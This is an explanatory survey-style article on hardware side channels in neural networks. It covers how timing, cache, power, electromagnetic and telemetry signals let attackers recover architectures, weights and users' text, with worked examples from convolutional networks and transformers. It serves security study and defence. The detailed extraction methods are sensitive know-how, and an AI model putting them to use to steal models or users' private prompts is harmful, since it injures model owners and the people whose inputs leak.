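# Hardware side channels in transformers and newer neural network architectures

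## What is a hardware side channel, and what can it reveal about a neural network?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the data using *weights*, which are numbers learned in training. A large network has billions of them. The *architecture* is the kind, order, number and size of the layers. Developers often keep the weights and architecture secret, and users often have reasons to keep their inputs private. But running a network on a chip takes time, draws current, produces heat, moves data and emits radio waves. A *side channel* is any such measurable by-product that carries information about the computation.

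The idea of a side channel comes from cryptography, where the secret is usually a short key. The US standards institute NIST's glossary entry *Side-Channel Attack* still defines the term in relation to cryptosystems, and lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions as signals an attacker could use. Research on neural networks uses most of these signals, as well as others that arise when several programs share one machine.

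Suppose, for example, that a program checks a password by comparing it with the stored one letter by letter, and stops at the first mismatch. It takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right, so someone who can time the rejections can find the first letter, then the second, and so on. For a password of eight lowercase letters, that takes at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses, compared with roughly 209 billion for someone who learns only whether each guess is right. Real timings are noisy, so each guess would need repeating. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999), a paper on smart cards and similar devices, lists such comparisons among the operations that show up in a chip's power draw and sometimes in its timing.

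A *trace* is one recording of a side-channel signal over time. In the 1999 paper's example, sampling a one-millisecond operation five million times a second gives a trace of 5,000 points. A single trace from a smart card running the DES encryption standard showed all 16 rounds of the algorithm. Traces of neural networks are much longer. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded the radio emission of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran the small language model Llama 3.2 1B. The part of the trace covering one matrix multiplication has about 11 million points.

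The large features of a trace reflect the sequence of operations, and an attacker can sometimes identify them by eye in a single recording. The data values being processed also affect the signal, but noise can hide their faint effect in a single trace, so the attacker collects many traces and analyzes them statistically. In *correlation power analysis* (CPA), the attacker guesses a secret number, predicts the signal each guess would cause, and keeps the guess whose prediction best matches the traces. Attackers mostly learn the architecture from the large features and the weights from the faint differences.

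### The signals

Timing attacks need the least equipment. A deeper or wider network takes longer to run, and Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *SoK* that changes to a network's structure can greatly change its running time. Running time can also depend on the data, because some software skips multiplications by zero. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, describe an attack that used the resulting time differences to predict how a network had classified its input.

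The cache side channel is a special case of the timing side channel. A cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that holds recently used data. A read that finds its data there is called a hit. Otherwise it is a miss, and the data has to come from main memory, which takes around ten times as long (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *I Know What You Said*). Two programs that share a cache therefore affect each other's reading speed, even when the operating system keeps their memory apart. In Flush+Reload, the attacker removes a piece of shared data from the cache, waits, and times a read of it. A fast read means that the victim fetched the data in the meantime. Prime+Probe doesn't need shared data. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data and later checks which pieces the victim's data has pushed out.

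When a model does not fit on the chip, the chip keeps fetching pieces of it from separate memory, and each fetch carries an address. Encrypting the memory hides its contents but can leave the addresses visible. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi describe an attack that needed only these addresses. It targeted custom *accelerators*, which are chips, or units of a chip, built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. One layer writes its output and the next layer reads it back from the same place, so the switch from writing to reading shows where one layer ends and the next begins.

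Transistors use energy when they switch, because switching moves charge, and how many switch depends on the operation and the data. An attacker with the device on a lab bench can record the resulting power draw with equipment that samples billions of times a second. Many chips also measure their own power, temperature and usage and report them to software, which is called *telemetry*, but these readings come much more slowly. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used seven readings a second from NVIDIA's reporting tool. That rate may be enough to tell a large model from a small one, but it is far too slow to capture anything as brief as a single multiplication.

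Temperature changes even more slowly, because heat builds up over seconds. Chaudhuri and colleagues still saw it rise in steps during two minutes of transformer inference on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, and the rate of increase correlated with model size.

The same moving charges that draw power also radiate. *Near-field* measurements come from a probe right at the chip, where the attacker can aim at one part of it. *Far-field* measurements come from a distance, where the emissions of the whole device blend together. A common formula puts the boundary at

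$$R = \frac{2D^2}{\lambda}$$

where $D$ is the largest dimension of the radiating part and $\lambda$ the wavelength. For a source 30 cm long that radiates at 1 GHz (a wavelength of 30 cm), the far field starts at about 60 cm. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, found that a GPU's emission still leaked information 100 cm away and through glass. They call their far-field work on a language model, with an RTX 4090 graphics card, exploratory and a proof of concept, so it shows that a signal exists more than it shows a working theft.

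Contention occurs when two programs need the same hardware unit at the same time. One has to wait, and the wait can be measured. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes an attack on a GPU that several virtual machines took turns using, in which the overhead of switching between programs revealed the layers of the victim's network. It also covers contention in the cache of a second GPU, which the attacker reached over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a timing channel between two GPUs without such a link. The delays come from the host computer's memory, which both GPUs share, and vary with how much of it the victim's transfers touch.

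### What the chip computes

How much these signals reveal depends on how the chip's work changes from one model to another and from one input to the next. The basic step in nearly every neural network is a weighted sum, in which the chip multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products and adds a constant, the bias:

$$c = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_n w_n + b$$

A neural network layer needs many multiplications and additions, which software groups into matrix multiplications. *Cache Telepathy* (2018), an early attack on image networks, uses the cache to infer how many matrix multiplications a network performs and how large the matrices are. The architecture determines both, so the attacker can rule out nearly every other architecture.

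A *convolutional network* slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image and takes a weighted sum at each position. A kernel's stride is the distance it moves at each step, and pooling layers between the convolutional layers shrink the data. *BarraCUDA* (2023), a study of weight theft from small GPUs, notes that matrix multiplication is one of the most common ways to run both convolutional layers and dense layers, in which every input feeds every output.

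*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models. It works on *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The computation begins by looking up each token's own row in a large table, the embedding table. The results then pass through a series of blocks with the same structure (Llama 3.2 1B has 16). Each block contains an attention step and a feed-forward step, and the feed-forward step is made of dense layers.

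Attention is how information passes between tokens. Three learned weight matrices turn each token's numbers into three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The chip takes the dot product of one token's query with the keys of the tokens it may draw on (another weighted sum), divides each result by the square root of the key length $d_k$, and applies a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. The output is the mix of the values in those shares. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens packed into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, this reads

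$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The shares change with every input, but the three matrices that produce $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stay fixed, and an attacker trying to steal the model wants those matrices. A transformer runs several such attention steps, called *heads*, in parallel, and the number of heads is part of the architecture. *Attention Is All You Need* uses dot products partly because they run fast on highly optimized matrix multiplication code. This helps side-channel attackers, who had already studied matrix multiplication in convolutional networks.

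Text generation has two phases. In *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first new token. In *decode*, it produces one token at a time, and each new token becomes input for the next step. The software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the *KV cache* so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The KV cache grows with every token. It is data that the software manages, not one of the hardware caches described above, which are parts of the chip. Each decode step ends by multiplying the model's final vector by a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. In Llama 3.2 1B, the vector has 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so this multiplication takes about 263 million products for each new token.

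These phases are visible in the trace that Alhalawani and colleagues recorded from the Raspberry Pi, which has one large prefill stretch followed by four repeating decode stretches, for five output tokens. The trace of a single token shows the embedding lookup, the 16 blocks, a normalisation and the large final multiplication. The researchers had fixed the processor's clock speed, which probably makes the pattern tidier than it would be on a device in ordinary use. In some newer language models, called *mixture of experts* models, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, or *experts*, so the path through the model also depends on the text.

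Large models mostly run on GPUs. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* documentation describes a GPU as a collection of streaming multiprocessors, and a program's launch as the start of many threads that execute the same code in parallel. Inside a multiprocessor, the threads run in groups of 32 called *warps*, and units called Tensor Cores multiply small matrices in a single operation. Isolating one weight is harder on a GPU because many multiplications happen at the same time and the order in which the warps run can differ between recordings. But the threads of a warp usually work on the same slice of weights or inputs. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues used this regularity to predict the energy use of the whole warp, and needed less data than earlier work that had modelled one thread and treated the other 31 as noise.

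### What a thief would want

The architecture is usually the first target, because other thefts build on it. In the *SoK* survey, Horváth and colleagues found that every published method for extracting weights by physical measurement either recovers the architecture first or assumes that the attacker knows it. Even without the weights, the architecture shows a competitor which design choices worked well, and it lets an attacker train a similar model and search it for inputs that fool the original.

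Papers that claim architecture theft do not always make clear whether they mean identification or the stronger result, reconstruction. *Identification* means picking the victim out of a list of models the attacker has already measured, while *reconstruction* means working out an architecture the attacker has never seen. Of the 16 works on architecture that Horváth and colleagues tabulate, five only rank known candidates. Identification is of little use against a secret new design, but many products run a public model under another name, and an attacker who identifies that model can download its weights.

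Most of a model's monetary value is in its weights. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate of over $100 million for training models such as GPT-4, and whoever has the weights can run the model without that expense. The number of weights gives some protection, since a language model has billions of them, while a cryptographic key may have only 128 bits. But Horvath and colleagues point out in *Kraken* that a thief may not need them all. Companies often adapt a public model with a method called LoRA, which changes only a small set of weights, so only that set is secret. Attackers can also copy a model without touching the hardware. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks that put many questions to a model's public interface and train an imitation on the answers. Providers can limit the number of questions or make the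 answers less precise, but neither measure stops someone with a probe on the chip.

Some attackers want the inputs and outputs because they are spying on the user, and they may have no interest in the model. The inputs might be medical images, legal questions or private letters. Gao and colleagues note that people run language models on their own computers for confidential email and personal advice, so a leak on the local machine defeats the purpose. Inputs and outputs are hard to keep apart in a language model, because each output token returns as an input and goes through the same embedding lookup as the prompt.

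Attackers who want a model's weights also start with different knowledge from those who want the text it processes. CPA against weights requires known inputs, so the attacker usually has to be able to send the model data. An attacker who wants the text often already knows the weights, since many people run models whose weights are public.

### Where the attacker stands

An attacker who has the device can open the case, place a probe on the chip and run the model as often as they like. This scenario fits cameras, phones, cars and medical equipment. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. Physical attacks often also assume a second, identical device, on which the attacker can record traces with known labels before attacking the victim's device. This step is called *profiling*.

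Attacks from near the device require less of the attacker, but papers use the word "proximity" loosely. Alhalawani and colleagues describe an attacker who has only passive physical proximity and never interacts with the victim's software. Their probe sat on the underside of the circuit board, directly beneath the processor, which in practice amounts to having the device in hand. An attacker in the next room would have to use far-field signals, for which there is much less evidence.

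A *co-located attacker* runs their own program on the victim's machine or chip, without physical access to it. In the attack of Gao and colleagues, this program is an ordinary application without special privileges. It never sends the language model a request, but it needs read access to the model file or some other way to share memory with the victim, and the embedding lookup has to run on the CPU. Moving that lookup to another processor may not stop a co-located attacker. *SLAC* (2026) describes an attacker on the CPU of an Apple M-series chip who monitors a cache shared by the CPU and GPU while a language model runs on the GPU through the PyTorch library.

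Reading telemetry takes less skill. Chaudhuri and colleagues assume an attacker who rents one slice of a cloud GPU while the victim rents another. The power and temperature readings come from sensors on the physical card, so by their account the readings still cover the whole card when it is divided into virtual GPUs. They also report that the attacker needs no administrator rights. When they reported this to NVIDIA, the company replied that operators should switch telemetry off for security-sensitive uses.

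The most distant attacker watches a remote service. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) consider an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, who can see the encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot. Encryption hides the words, but the encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant. When a service sends its answer token by token, the attacker can record the sizes and arrival times of the packets, and McDonald and Bar Or tried to recognise the topic of the prompt from this trace. The packet sizes are by-products of the network protocol and don't depend on the chip, but the timing partly does, because the service cannot send a token before the chip has generated it.

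The company that owns the machine could occupy several of these positions at once. Trusted execution environments are hardware features that isolate a program and its data from the machine's operating system. They are meant to keep out even the owner, but they have a history of many side-channel attacks. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of these environments, finds no systematic study of leaks within them that are specific to attention patterns, the KV cache or speculative decoding (where a model drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them to save time).

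### The question for newer models

Much of what researchers know about these leaks comes from older designs. A table in the 2024 *SoK* paper lists 27 works on physical attacks, all of which target convolutional networks, plain stacks of dense layers or binary networks, whose weights take only two values. Transformers also use matrix multiplication, but they repeat blocks of the same shape, while the layers of a convolutional network vary. Transformers also feed their own output back in. It is therefore still unclear how far the older findings apply to transformers, mixture-of-experts models and other newer designs, and which leaks are new.

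The survey by Mohammadi and colleagues says that side channels in transformers remain "largely unexplored", but several studies from 2025 and 2026 present attacks on transformers' architecture, weights and users' text. The survey's reference list includes three of the 2025 studies.

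## How is the structure of a convolutional network recovered?

Convolutional networks are the baseline for judging attacks on transformers, because researchers have reconstructed some of them almost completely. The data passing between two layers is a stack of square grids called *channels*. A colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue. Each *filter* in a convolutional layer is a stack of kernels, one for every input channel, and produces one output channel, so a layer with 256 filters outputs 256 channels. To recover the architecture, an attacker has to find the number of filters, the kernel width, the stride and the padding (extra values around the edge of the input) for every layer, as well as where pooling takes place and which layer feeds which.

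### Solving for layer shapes from memory addresses

Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) published the first attack on the architecture of a convolutional network running on a hardware accelerator. Their attacker cannot see inside the chip, but can record the address and time of every access to external memory, and whether it is a read or a write. The attacker can also send inputs to the network, and so knows their size.

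Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava describe the method in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. The attacker first finds the layer boundaries, the points where the chip starts to read back what it has just written. The attacker then counts the addresses used between two boundaries. Addresses the chip writes hold the layer's output, and addresses it reads but never writes hold weights. A read from an output written several layers earlier reveals a shortcut, a connection that skips layers.

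The sizes of these regions give equations for the layer's shape. If $w$ is the width of a grid, $d$ the number of channels and $f$ the kernel width, then

$$\text{output region} = w_{out}^2\,d_{out} \qquad \text{weight region} = f^2\,d_{in}\,d_{out}$$

The stride $s$ and the padding $p$ on each side link the input width to the output width:

$$w_{out} = \frac{w_{in} - f + 2p}{s} + 1$$

Pooling shrinks the grid by a similar formula. Only a few solutions fit, because all the unknowns are whole numbers, a stride is never larger than its kernel, and each layer's input is the previous layer's output.

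More than one layer structure can fit the same sizes. The second layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, receives 27 by 27 grids in 96 channels, reads 614,400 weights and writes 43,264 numbers. These sizes exactly match a layer of 256 filters with 5 by 5 kernels, followed by pooling down to 13 by 13, but they also exactly match a layer of 64 filters with 10 by 10 kernels and a 26 by 26 output.

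Run time rules out some of the remaining solutions because it is proportional to the number of multiplications, as Liu, Zuzak and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. The two versions of AlexNet's second layer need about 448 million and 415 million multiplications, a difference of only 7%, and Hua, Zhang and Suh kept both. They ended up with 24 candidates for the whole network, from two versions of the first layer, two of the second and six of the fifth (2 × 2 × 6). Those choices determine the other convolutional layers.

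An attacker can feasibly train 24 networks and keep the most accurate. The trained candidates for AlexNet ranged from 46.5% to 58.8% accuracy. The most accurate candidate may not have the original structure, but Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava argue that this hardly matters to an attacker who wants a network that does the same job.

Deeper networks do not necessarily leave more candidates. When Hua, Zhang and Suh simulated the memory traffic of four small networks with four, five, seven and eight layers, their method left 4, 6, 1 and 8 candidates respectively. Repeated modules can also reduce the number of candidates. SqueezeNet, a compact network with eight similar modules, allows a very large number of combinations if every module may differ. The researchers assumed that all eight were identical, which is how designers usually build such networks, and this left nine candidates.

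Weerasena and Mishra (2023), in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, narrowed the search further by also using the way data moves within the accelerator. When a filter slides across an image, neighbouring positions overlap, so the chip's multiplication units pass the shared inputs to one another and fetch only the new ones. The number of new inputs depends on the stride, which is ambiguous from the main-memory addresses alone. The attack recovered the structures of AlexNet, VGG-16 and two other networks, using some assumptions about typical pooling layers. It requires a stronger attacker, who can observe traffic that normally never leaves the chip. Weerasena and Mishra suggest that a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture, could make this possible.

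### Reading matrix sizes from the cache

An attacker who shares a CPU with the victim usually can't watch the memory addresses, but Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas read matrix sizes from the cache in *Cache Telepathy*, and these sizes give similar equations. When software runs a convolutional layer as a single matrix multiplication, one of the two matrices has a row for each filter. The row lists all of that filter's weights, so its length is the number of input channels times the square of the kernel width.

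Suppose the attacker finds a filter matrix with 64 rows and 576 columns, and already knows from the previous layer that the input has 64 channels. The layer then has 64 filters, and each has 576 weights spread over 64 channels:

$$f = \sqrt{\frac{576}{64}} = \sqrt{9} = 3$$

The kernels are 3 by 3.

The attacker finds the matrix sizes by counting blocks. Matrix libraries cut large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache, and call the same few functions for each block. With Flush+Reload or Prime+Probe, the attacker can see when the victim runs these functions, and the number of calls gives the number of blocks. The block size is in the library's source code or can be worked out by experiment. The final blocks are usually smaller, so the attacker estimates their size from how long they take to process. If a dimension is no more than twice the block size, the attacker may learn only a range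 of possible sizes.

The equations often close that gap. For one layer of ResNet-50, a deep image network with shortcuts, the cache measurement put a matrix dimension between 68 and 384, and the preceding layer's filter count at 118. Dividing the dimension by the filter count has to give a perfect square. A 2 by 2 kernel would need a dimension of 472, which is out of range, so the kernel had to be 1 by 1. (If the input came from a different earlier layer, another answer was possible, and the researchers kept that one as well.)

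The matrix sizes do not reveal some features of the network. A stride of two and a pooling layer of width two shrink the data in the same way, so an attacker cannot tell them apart. Shortcuts require an extra addition, which lengthens the pause between two matrix multiplications, but in the later modules of ResNet-50 the matrices were too small for the longer pause to be noticeable.

Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas tested the attack on a Dell workstation with a four-core Intel Xeon E3 processor. The victim ran VGG-16 or ResNet-50 on one core and the attacker's program ran on another, with only the last-level cache in common. They measured success by how many architectures remained possible:

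| Library and cache technique | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | more than 5.4 × 10¹² | more than 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, either technique | 16 | 512 |
| Intel MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| Intel MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The starting figures depend on what counts as a reasonable network. For VGG-16, the researchers allowed 32 possible filter counts and 11 kernel widths, or 352 options per layer. They counted only the network's five distinct kinds of layer, which gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 × 10¹², candidates. They also assumed that an attacker without a side channel already knows the number and types of the layers, so the true search space is larger still. The reduced figures matter more in practice because they determine the cost of the theft. Assuming two GPU-days of training per candidate at about $3 an hour, the researchers estimated a cost of roughly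 $2,000 for VGG-16 and $74,000 for ResNet-50 on OpenBLAS. The last row of the table shows how much the reduction depends on the software. MKL handles small matrices through a different code path, which Prime+Probe is too noisy to trace.

### Decoding the order of layers with a trained model

GPUs make the layer boundaries harder to find. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) describes how the software turns one convolutional layer into more than ten GPU programs, depending on the implementation. A typical network launches between 65 and 1,500 of them. Programs from different kinds of layers have such similar run times and memory traffic that an attacker often can't tell from a single program which kind it came from.

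The order of the layers still provides information because designers follow common patterns. A convolution often comes before a normalisation step and then an activation function, and pooling tends to come after those. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices* therefore uses context to identify layers, much as speech recognition uses it to identify an unclear syllable. The attacker trains a model on traces of known networks, then uses it to predict the most likely sequence of layers from a new trace.

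*Leaky DNN* (2020) applied learned decoding to a GPU that the attacker and victim take turns using. The attacker runs several programs to get regular turns and samples traces of the victim's activity at each switch. LSTMs, a type of sequence model, then label the layers and their settings. The victim has to be training its network, because training repeats the same layers many times, giving the attacker many chances to correct mistakes. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues report high accuracy for several families of networks on an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card. *DeepCache* (2024) applies learned decoding to the CPU's shared cache, and Mohammadi and colleagues list it alongside *Cache Telepathy* as a way to recover convolutional networks during ordinary use.

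Compilers complicate the decoding by merging several operations into one to save time. *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (2024) uses one model to learn which operations the compiler has merged and another to turn the result into a sequence of layers. The approach worked on recurrent networks as well as convolutional ones.

A learned decoder may fail on a layer setting that was not among its training examples, a weakness that solving equations doesn't share. This weakness matters most for reconstruction.

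### TPUXtract: testing every possible layer on the chip itself

*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by training nothing in advance. It attacks the Edge TPU, a small accelerator that Google sells for running networks on local devices. Google doesn't publish the chip's internal design or instruction set. The researchers removed the cooling fan and heat sink from a Coral Dev Board, which contains the chip, and held a probe just above the part of the chip with the strongest emission. The trace from one run of the victim network shows its layers one after another.

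They listed every combination of settings they considered plausible for a layer. A convolution had nine filter counts, six kernel widths, two activation functions, two strides and two kinds of padding, for 432 combinations. Depthwise convolutions (where each filter processes only one channel), pooling layers and dense layers brought the total to 5,528.

A trained classifier would have difficulty identifying layers from this list, because a layer's trace also depends on the layers before it. The same pooling layer requires more computation after a convolution with 32 filters than after one with 8. To recognise the second layer in every possible context, the classifier would have to distinguish about 30 million pairs (5,528 × 5,528), and each additional layer would multiply that number by 5,528.

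Kurian and colleagues instead recovered the network one layer at a time, starting from the front. They built a one-layer network for each of the 5,528 settings, ran each on the same kind of chip, and recorded its emission. Such a recording of a known network is called a *template*. They slid each template along the start of the victim's trace and calculated how closely the two matched. The best match gave the first layer's settings and where it began in the trace. They then kept that layer, added each of the 5,528 options after it, and repeated the comparison. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers, and each template needs only one trace.

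The attack recovered an average of 99.91% of the settings in 18 image-processing networks, which had between 28 and 242 layers. It made no mistakes in 14 of the networks and only small ones in the other four. In MobileNet V2, for example, it found 963 outputs for a dense layer that had 965, but got the other 307 settings right.

That accuracy does not cover the wiring between layers. All but one of the 18 networks have branches that rejoin, and the trace shows that two branches have merged but not where the second came from. When branches merge by addition, the researchers could find the source by setting the weights of earlier layers to zero and checking whether the signal from the addition weakened. An attacker would need a way to do this inside the victim's network, which the study did not address. The method fails when branches are concatenated. In the main test, the researchers assumed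 that the attacker guesses the connections correctly, although they found that a wrong guess did not disturb the recovery of later layers.

The researchers may also have used a longer list of settings than the one they published. The published list contains only kernels from 2 to 7 wide, but ResNet-50, one of the networks in the test, has many 1 by 1 kernels. A longer list would add to the running time. Even with 5,528 settings, each layer takes about three hours, so a network of 75 layers would need more than nine days and the largest one in the test about a month.

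The attacker also needs to be able to run their own models on the same setup, know the software environment, and feed the victim inputs of known size. This is realistic for a product that anyone can buy, though the weights remain secret.

### What these methods rely on

Most of these attacks work best when neighbouring layers differ in shape. *Cache Telepathy*, for instance, treats a run of identical multiplications as one layer processing several images at once. Judging from how the method works, it could also count a run of identical layers as one. Repeated layers are less of a problem when the attacker can see the boundaries between layers directly, as in the SqueezeNet case.

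Much of the structure can be worked out from equations that relate a layer's kernel width, stride, padding and pooling to the size of the data. These settings have to be whole numbers, so a rough range was enough to determine a layer of ResNet-50. TPUXtract uses no such equations, but it still needs every setting to change the trace visibly.

The sequence of operations also has to stay nearly the same whatever the input. Otherwise an attacker couldn't compare a template recorded with one image to a victim trace recorded with another, or read a layer's size from a single run. Some accelerators leave out zeros when they write a layer's output to memory, so the amount of traffic depends on the input and the weights. This makes the inferred sizes less reliable, but it also reveals information about the weights. Hua, Zhang and Suh chose inputs that activated only parts of a layer, counted the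 non-zero outputs, and used the counts to express the layer's weights as multiples of its bias.

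## What looks different when the model is a transformer?

The equations for convolutional networks work because the layers differ and each layer's output must fit the next layer's input. A transformer repeats one block, so an attacker has fewer numbers to find but also fewer equations. The block's arithmetic limits what anyone can infer from the sizes of its operations, however good the equipment. The limits below are inferred from the computation, and real traces also contain noise.

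### One block, repeated

Llama 3.2 1B, the small model from the Raspberry Pi measurements, is a good example because its configuration is public. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.models.llama3_2._model_builders* defines the model with twelve settings, six of which fix its sizes: 16 blocks, a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a *width* of 2,048 (the length of the vector that carries each token from block to block), a feed-forward step that widens this vector to 8,192 numbers, 32 attention heads, and 8 key-value heads. In *grouped-query attention*, several query heads share one key head and one value head, which makes the KV cache smaller. Here, four query heads share each pair.

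The other six settings are the longest text the model accepts, a rate that matters only in training, a small constant in the normalisation step, two numbers used to encode positions in the text, and whether the embedding table is also used for the final multiplication. Most of these change the values the chip computes but not the amount or order of its work, so they should not appear in the large features of a trace. An attacker would have to guess them from similar models.

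Transformers leave an attacker far fewer possible architectures to consider than convolutional networks do. If the attacker allows for 100 depths, 100 widths, 20 feed-forward widths, 10 head counts and 10 ways of sharing key-value heads, there are 20 million combinations, compared with more than 6 × 10⁴⁶ for ResNet-50 in *Cache Telepathy*.

Depth is the easiest number to find, because the attacker only has to count the repeated blocks. Al Rafi, Feng and Jeon point out in *Revealing Secrets From Pre-trained Models* (2022) that an attacker needs several signals to find the layer boundaries in a convolutional network, because its layers are irregular. With BERT, an older transformer that reads text without generating it, they could tell the 12-block version from the 24-block version by counting.

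Every block takes in and puts out vectors of 2,048 numbers, though, so the sizes in later blocks give the same equations as those in the first. Averaging readings across blocks does reduce noise. If the errors in 16 readings are independent, their average has a quarter of the error of a single reading. But averaging can't recover a number that doesn't affect the readings.

Some newer models vary the pattern a little. The source code of vLLM, a program for serving language models, lets some blocks attend only to a window of recent tokens. The weights in these blocks can have the same shapes as those in the other blocks, so the difference would show up only with texts longer than the window.

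### What the matrix shapes give away

Write $d$ for the width, $h$ for the number of heads, $g$ for the number of key-value heads and $m$ for the feed-forward width. Each head works with queries and keys of length $d_k$, which is usually $d/h$. The software computes the queries for all heads in one multiplication, called the query projection, and its weight matrix has

$$d \times (h \cdot d_k) = d \times d$$

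entries. The number of heads cancels out. With 32 heads of length 64 or 16 heads of length 128, the matrix is 2,048 by 2,048 either way. The key and value projections are narrower, because there are fewer key-value heads:

$$d \times (g \cdot d_k) = d \times \left(d \cdot \frac{g}{h}\right)$$

| Multiplication | Shape of weights | Llama 3.2 1B | What the size gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query projection | $d \times d$ | 2,048 × 2,048 | width |
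| Key and value projections | $d \times dg/h$ | 2,048 × 512 each | ratio of key-value heads to heads |
| Output projection, which mixes the heads' results | $d \times d$ | 2,048 × 2,048 | nothing new |
| Feed-forward step, three matrices | $d \times m$ | 2,048 × 8,192 each | feed-forward width |
| Final multiplication | $d \times$ vocabulary | 2,048 × 128,256 | vocabulary size |

These shapes account for nearly all of the model's weights. One block has about 60.8 million weights, 16 blocks have 973 million, and the embedding table, which this model also uses for the final multiplication, adds 263 million. The total is 1.236 billion, consistent with the 1.23 billion on Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* model card. An attacker who measured every matrix's shape perfectly could calculate these counts but would still not know the number of heads.

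They would know that there are four heads for every key-value head, since 512 is a quarter of 2,048. PyTorch's attention code also rejects any model whose head count doesn't divide the width, or whose key-value head count doesn't divide the head count. That leaves ten possibilities, from 4 heads and 1 key-value head up to 2,048 heads and 512 key-value heads. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives 64 to 128 as the typical head length, so the likely options are 32 heads with 8 key-value heads, or 16 with 4.

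An attacker can't rely on convention to choose between those two. The larger model in the same family, Llama 3.2 3B, has a width of 3,072 and 24 heads, so its heads have length 128. An attacker who assumed the smaller model's head length of 64 would wrongly guess 48 heads.

The missing head count matters less to an attacker who goes on to steal the weights. They could run the stolen model with each of the ten possible head counts and keep the one that produces sensible text. An attacker who only wants the architecture has to pick one and train with it, and probably loses little if the pick is wrong.

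vLLM also allows the head length to be set separately from the width. The query matrix is then $d$ by $h \cdot d_k$ and need not be square, but its size still gives the product of head count and head length without separating them.

An attacker who can measure only running times learns less. If time is proportional to the number of multiplications, the feed-forward step takes 4.8 times as long as the attention projections in Llama 3.2 1B and 3 times as long in the 3B model. An attacker could use this ratio to tell the two models apart, but couldn't work out a model's width from it, because models of different widths can have the same proportions.

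### Attention scores and the fused kernel

The projections are only part of attention. The chip also has to compare the queries with the keys, which involves no weights. For a prompt of $N$ tokens, each head computes a score for every pair of tokens, and each score takes $d_k$ multiplications. Over all heads that makes

$$h \times N^2 \times d_k = N^2 d$$

so the head count cancels out again. Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, ran speed tests at a width of 2,048 with either 32 heads of length 64 or 16 heads of length 128, and the formula for the number of operations gives the same figure for both.

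Attention computes one score for each head and pair of tokens, so a block with $h$ heads produces $h \times N^2$ scores for a prompt of $N$ tokens. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 32 heads, a 1,000-token prompt produces 32 million scores per block. With 16 heads, it would produce 16 million. The queries, keys and values together come to only about 3 million numbers. If the chip writes the scores to its main memory, an attacker who can measure the memory traffic can work out the head count.

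The standard way of computing attention does that. One GPU program multiplies queries by keys and writes the scores to memory. A second reads the scores, applies softmax and writes the resulting shares to memory. A third reads the shares and multiplies them by the values. Programmers call a GPU program a *kernel*, which is different from a convolution kernel.

FlashAttention does all three steps in one *fused kernel* and never writes the scores out. The difficulty is softmax, which seems to need a whole row of scores at once because it divides by their total. But the output for one token is a fraction,

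$$o = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_j$ is its score against token $j$ and $v_j$ is that token's value vector. The top and the bottom are both running sums. The chip can load a small tile of keys and values, compute the scores for that tile, add to both sums and throw the scores away. It divides once, at the end. (It also tracks the largest score so far and rescales, because the exponentials would otherwise grow too large to store.)

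Dao and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-2 medium, an older language model, using an NVIDIA A100. For one forward and backward pass of attention with 16 heads, on 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each, traffic to the GPU's main memory fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB. They made the change to speed up attention, which it did, but it also removes the clearest sign of the number of heads.

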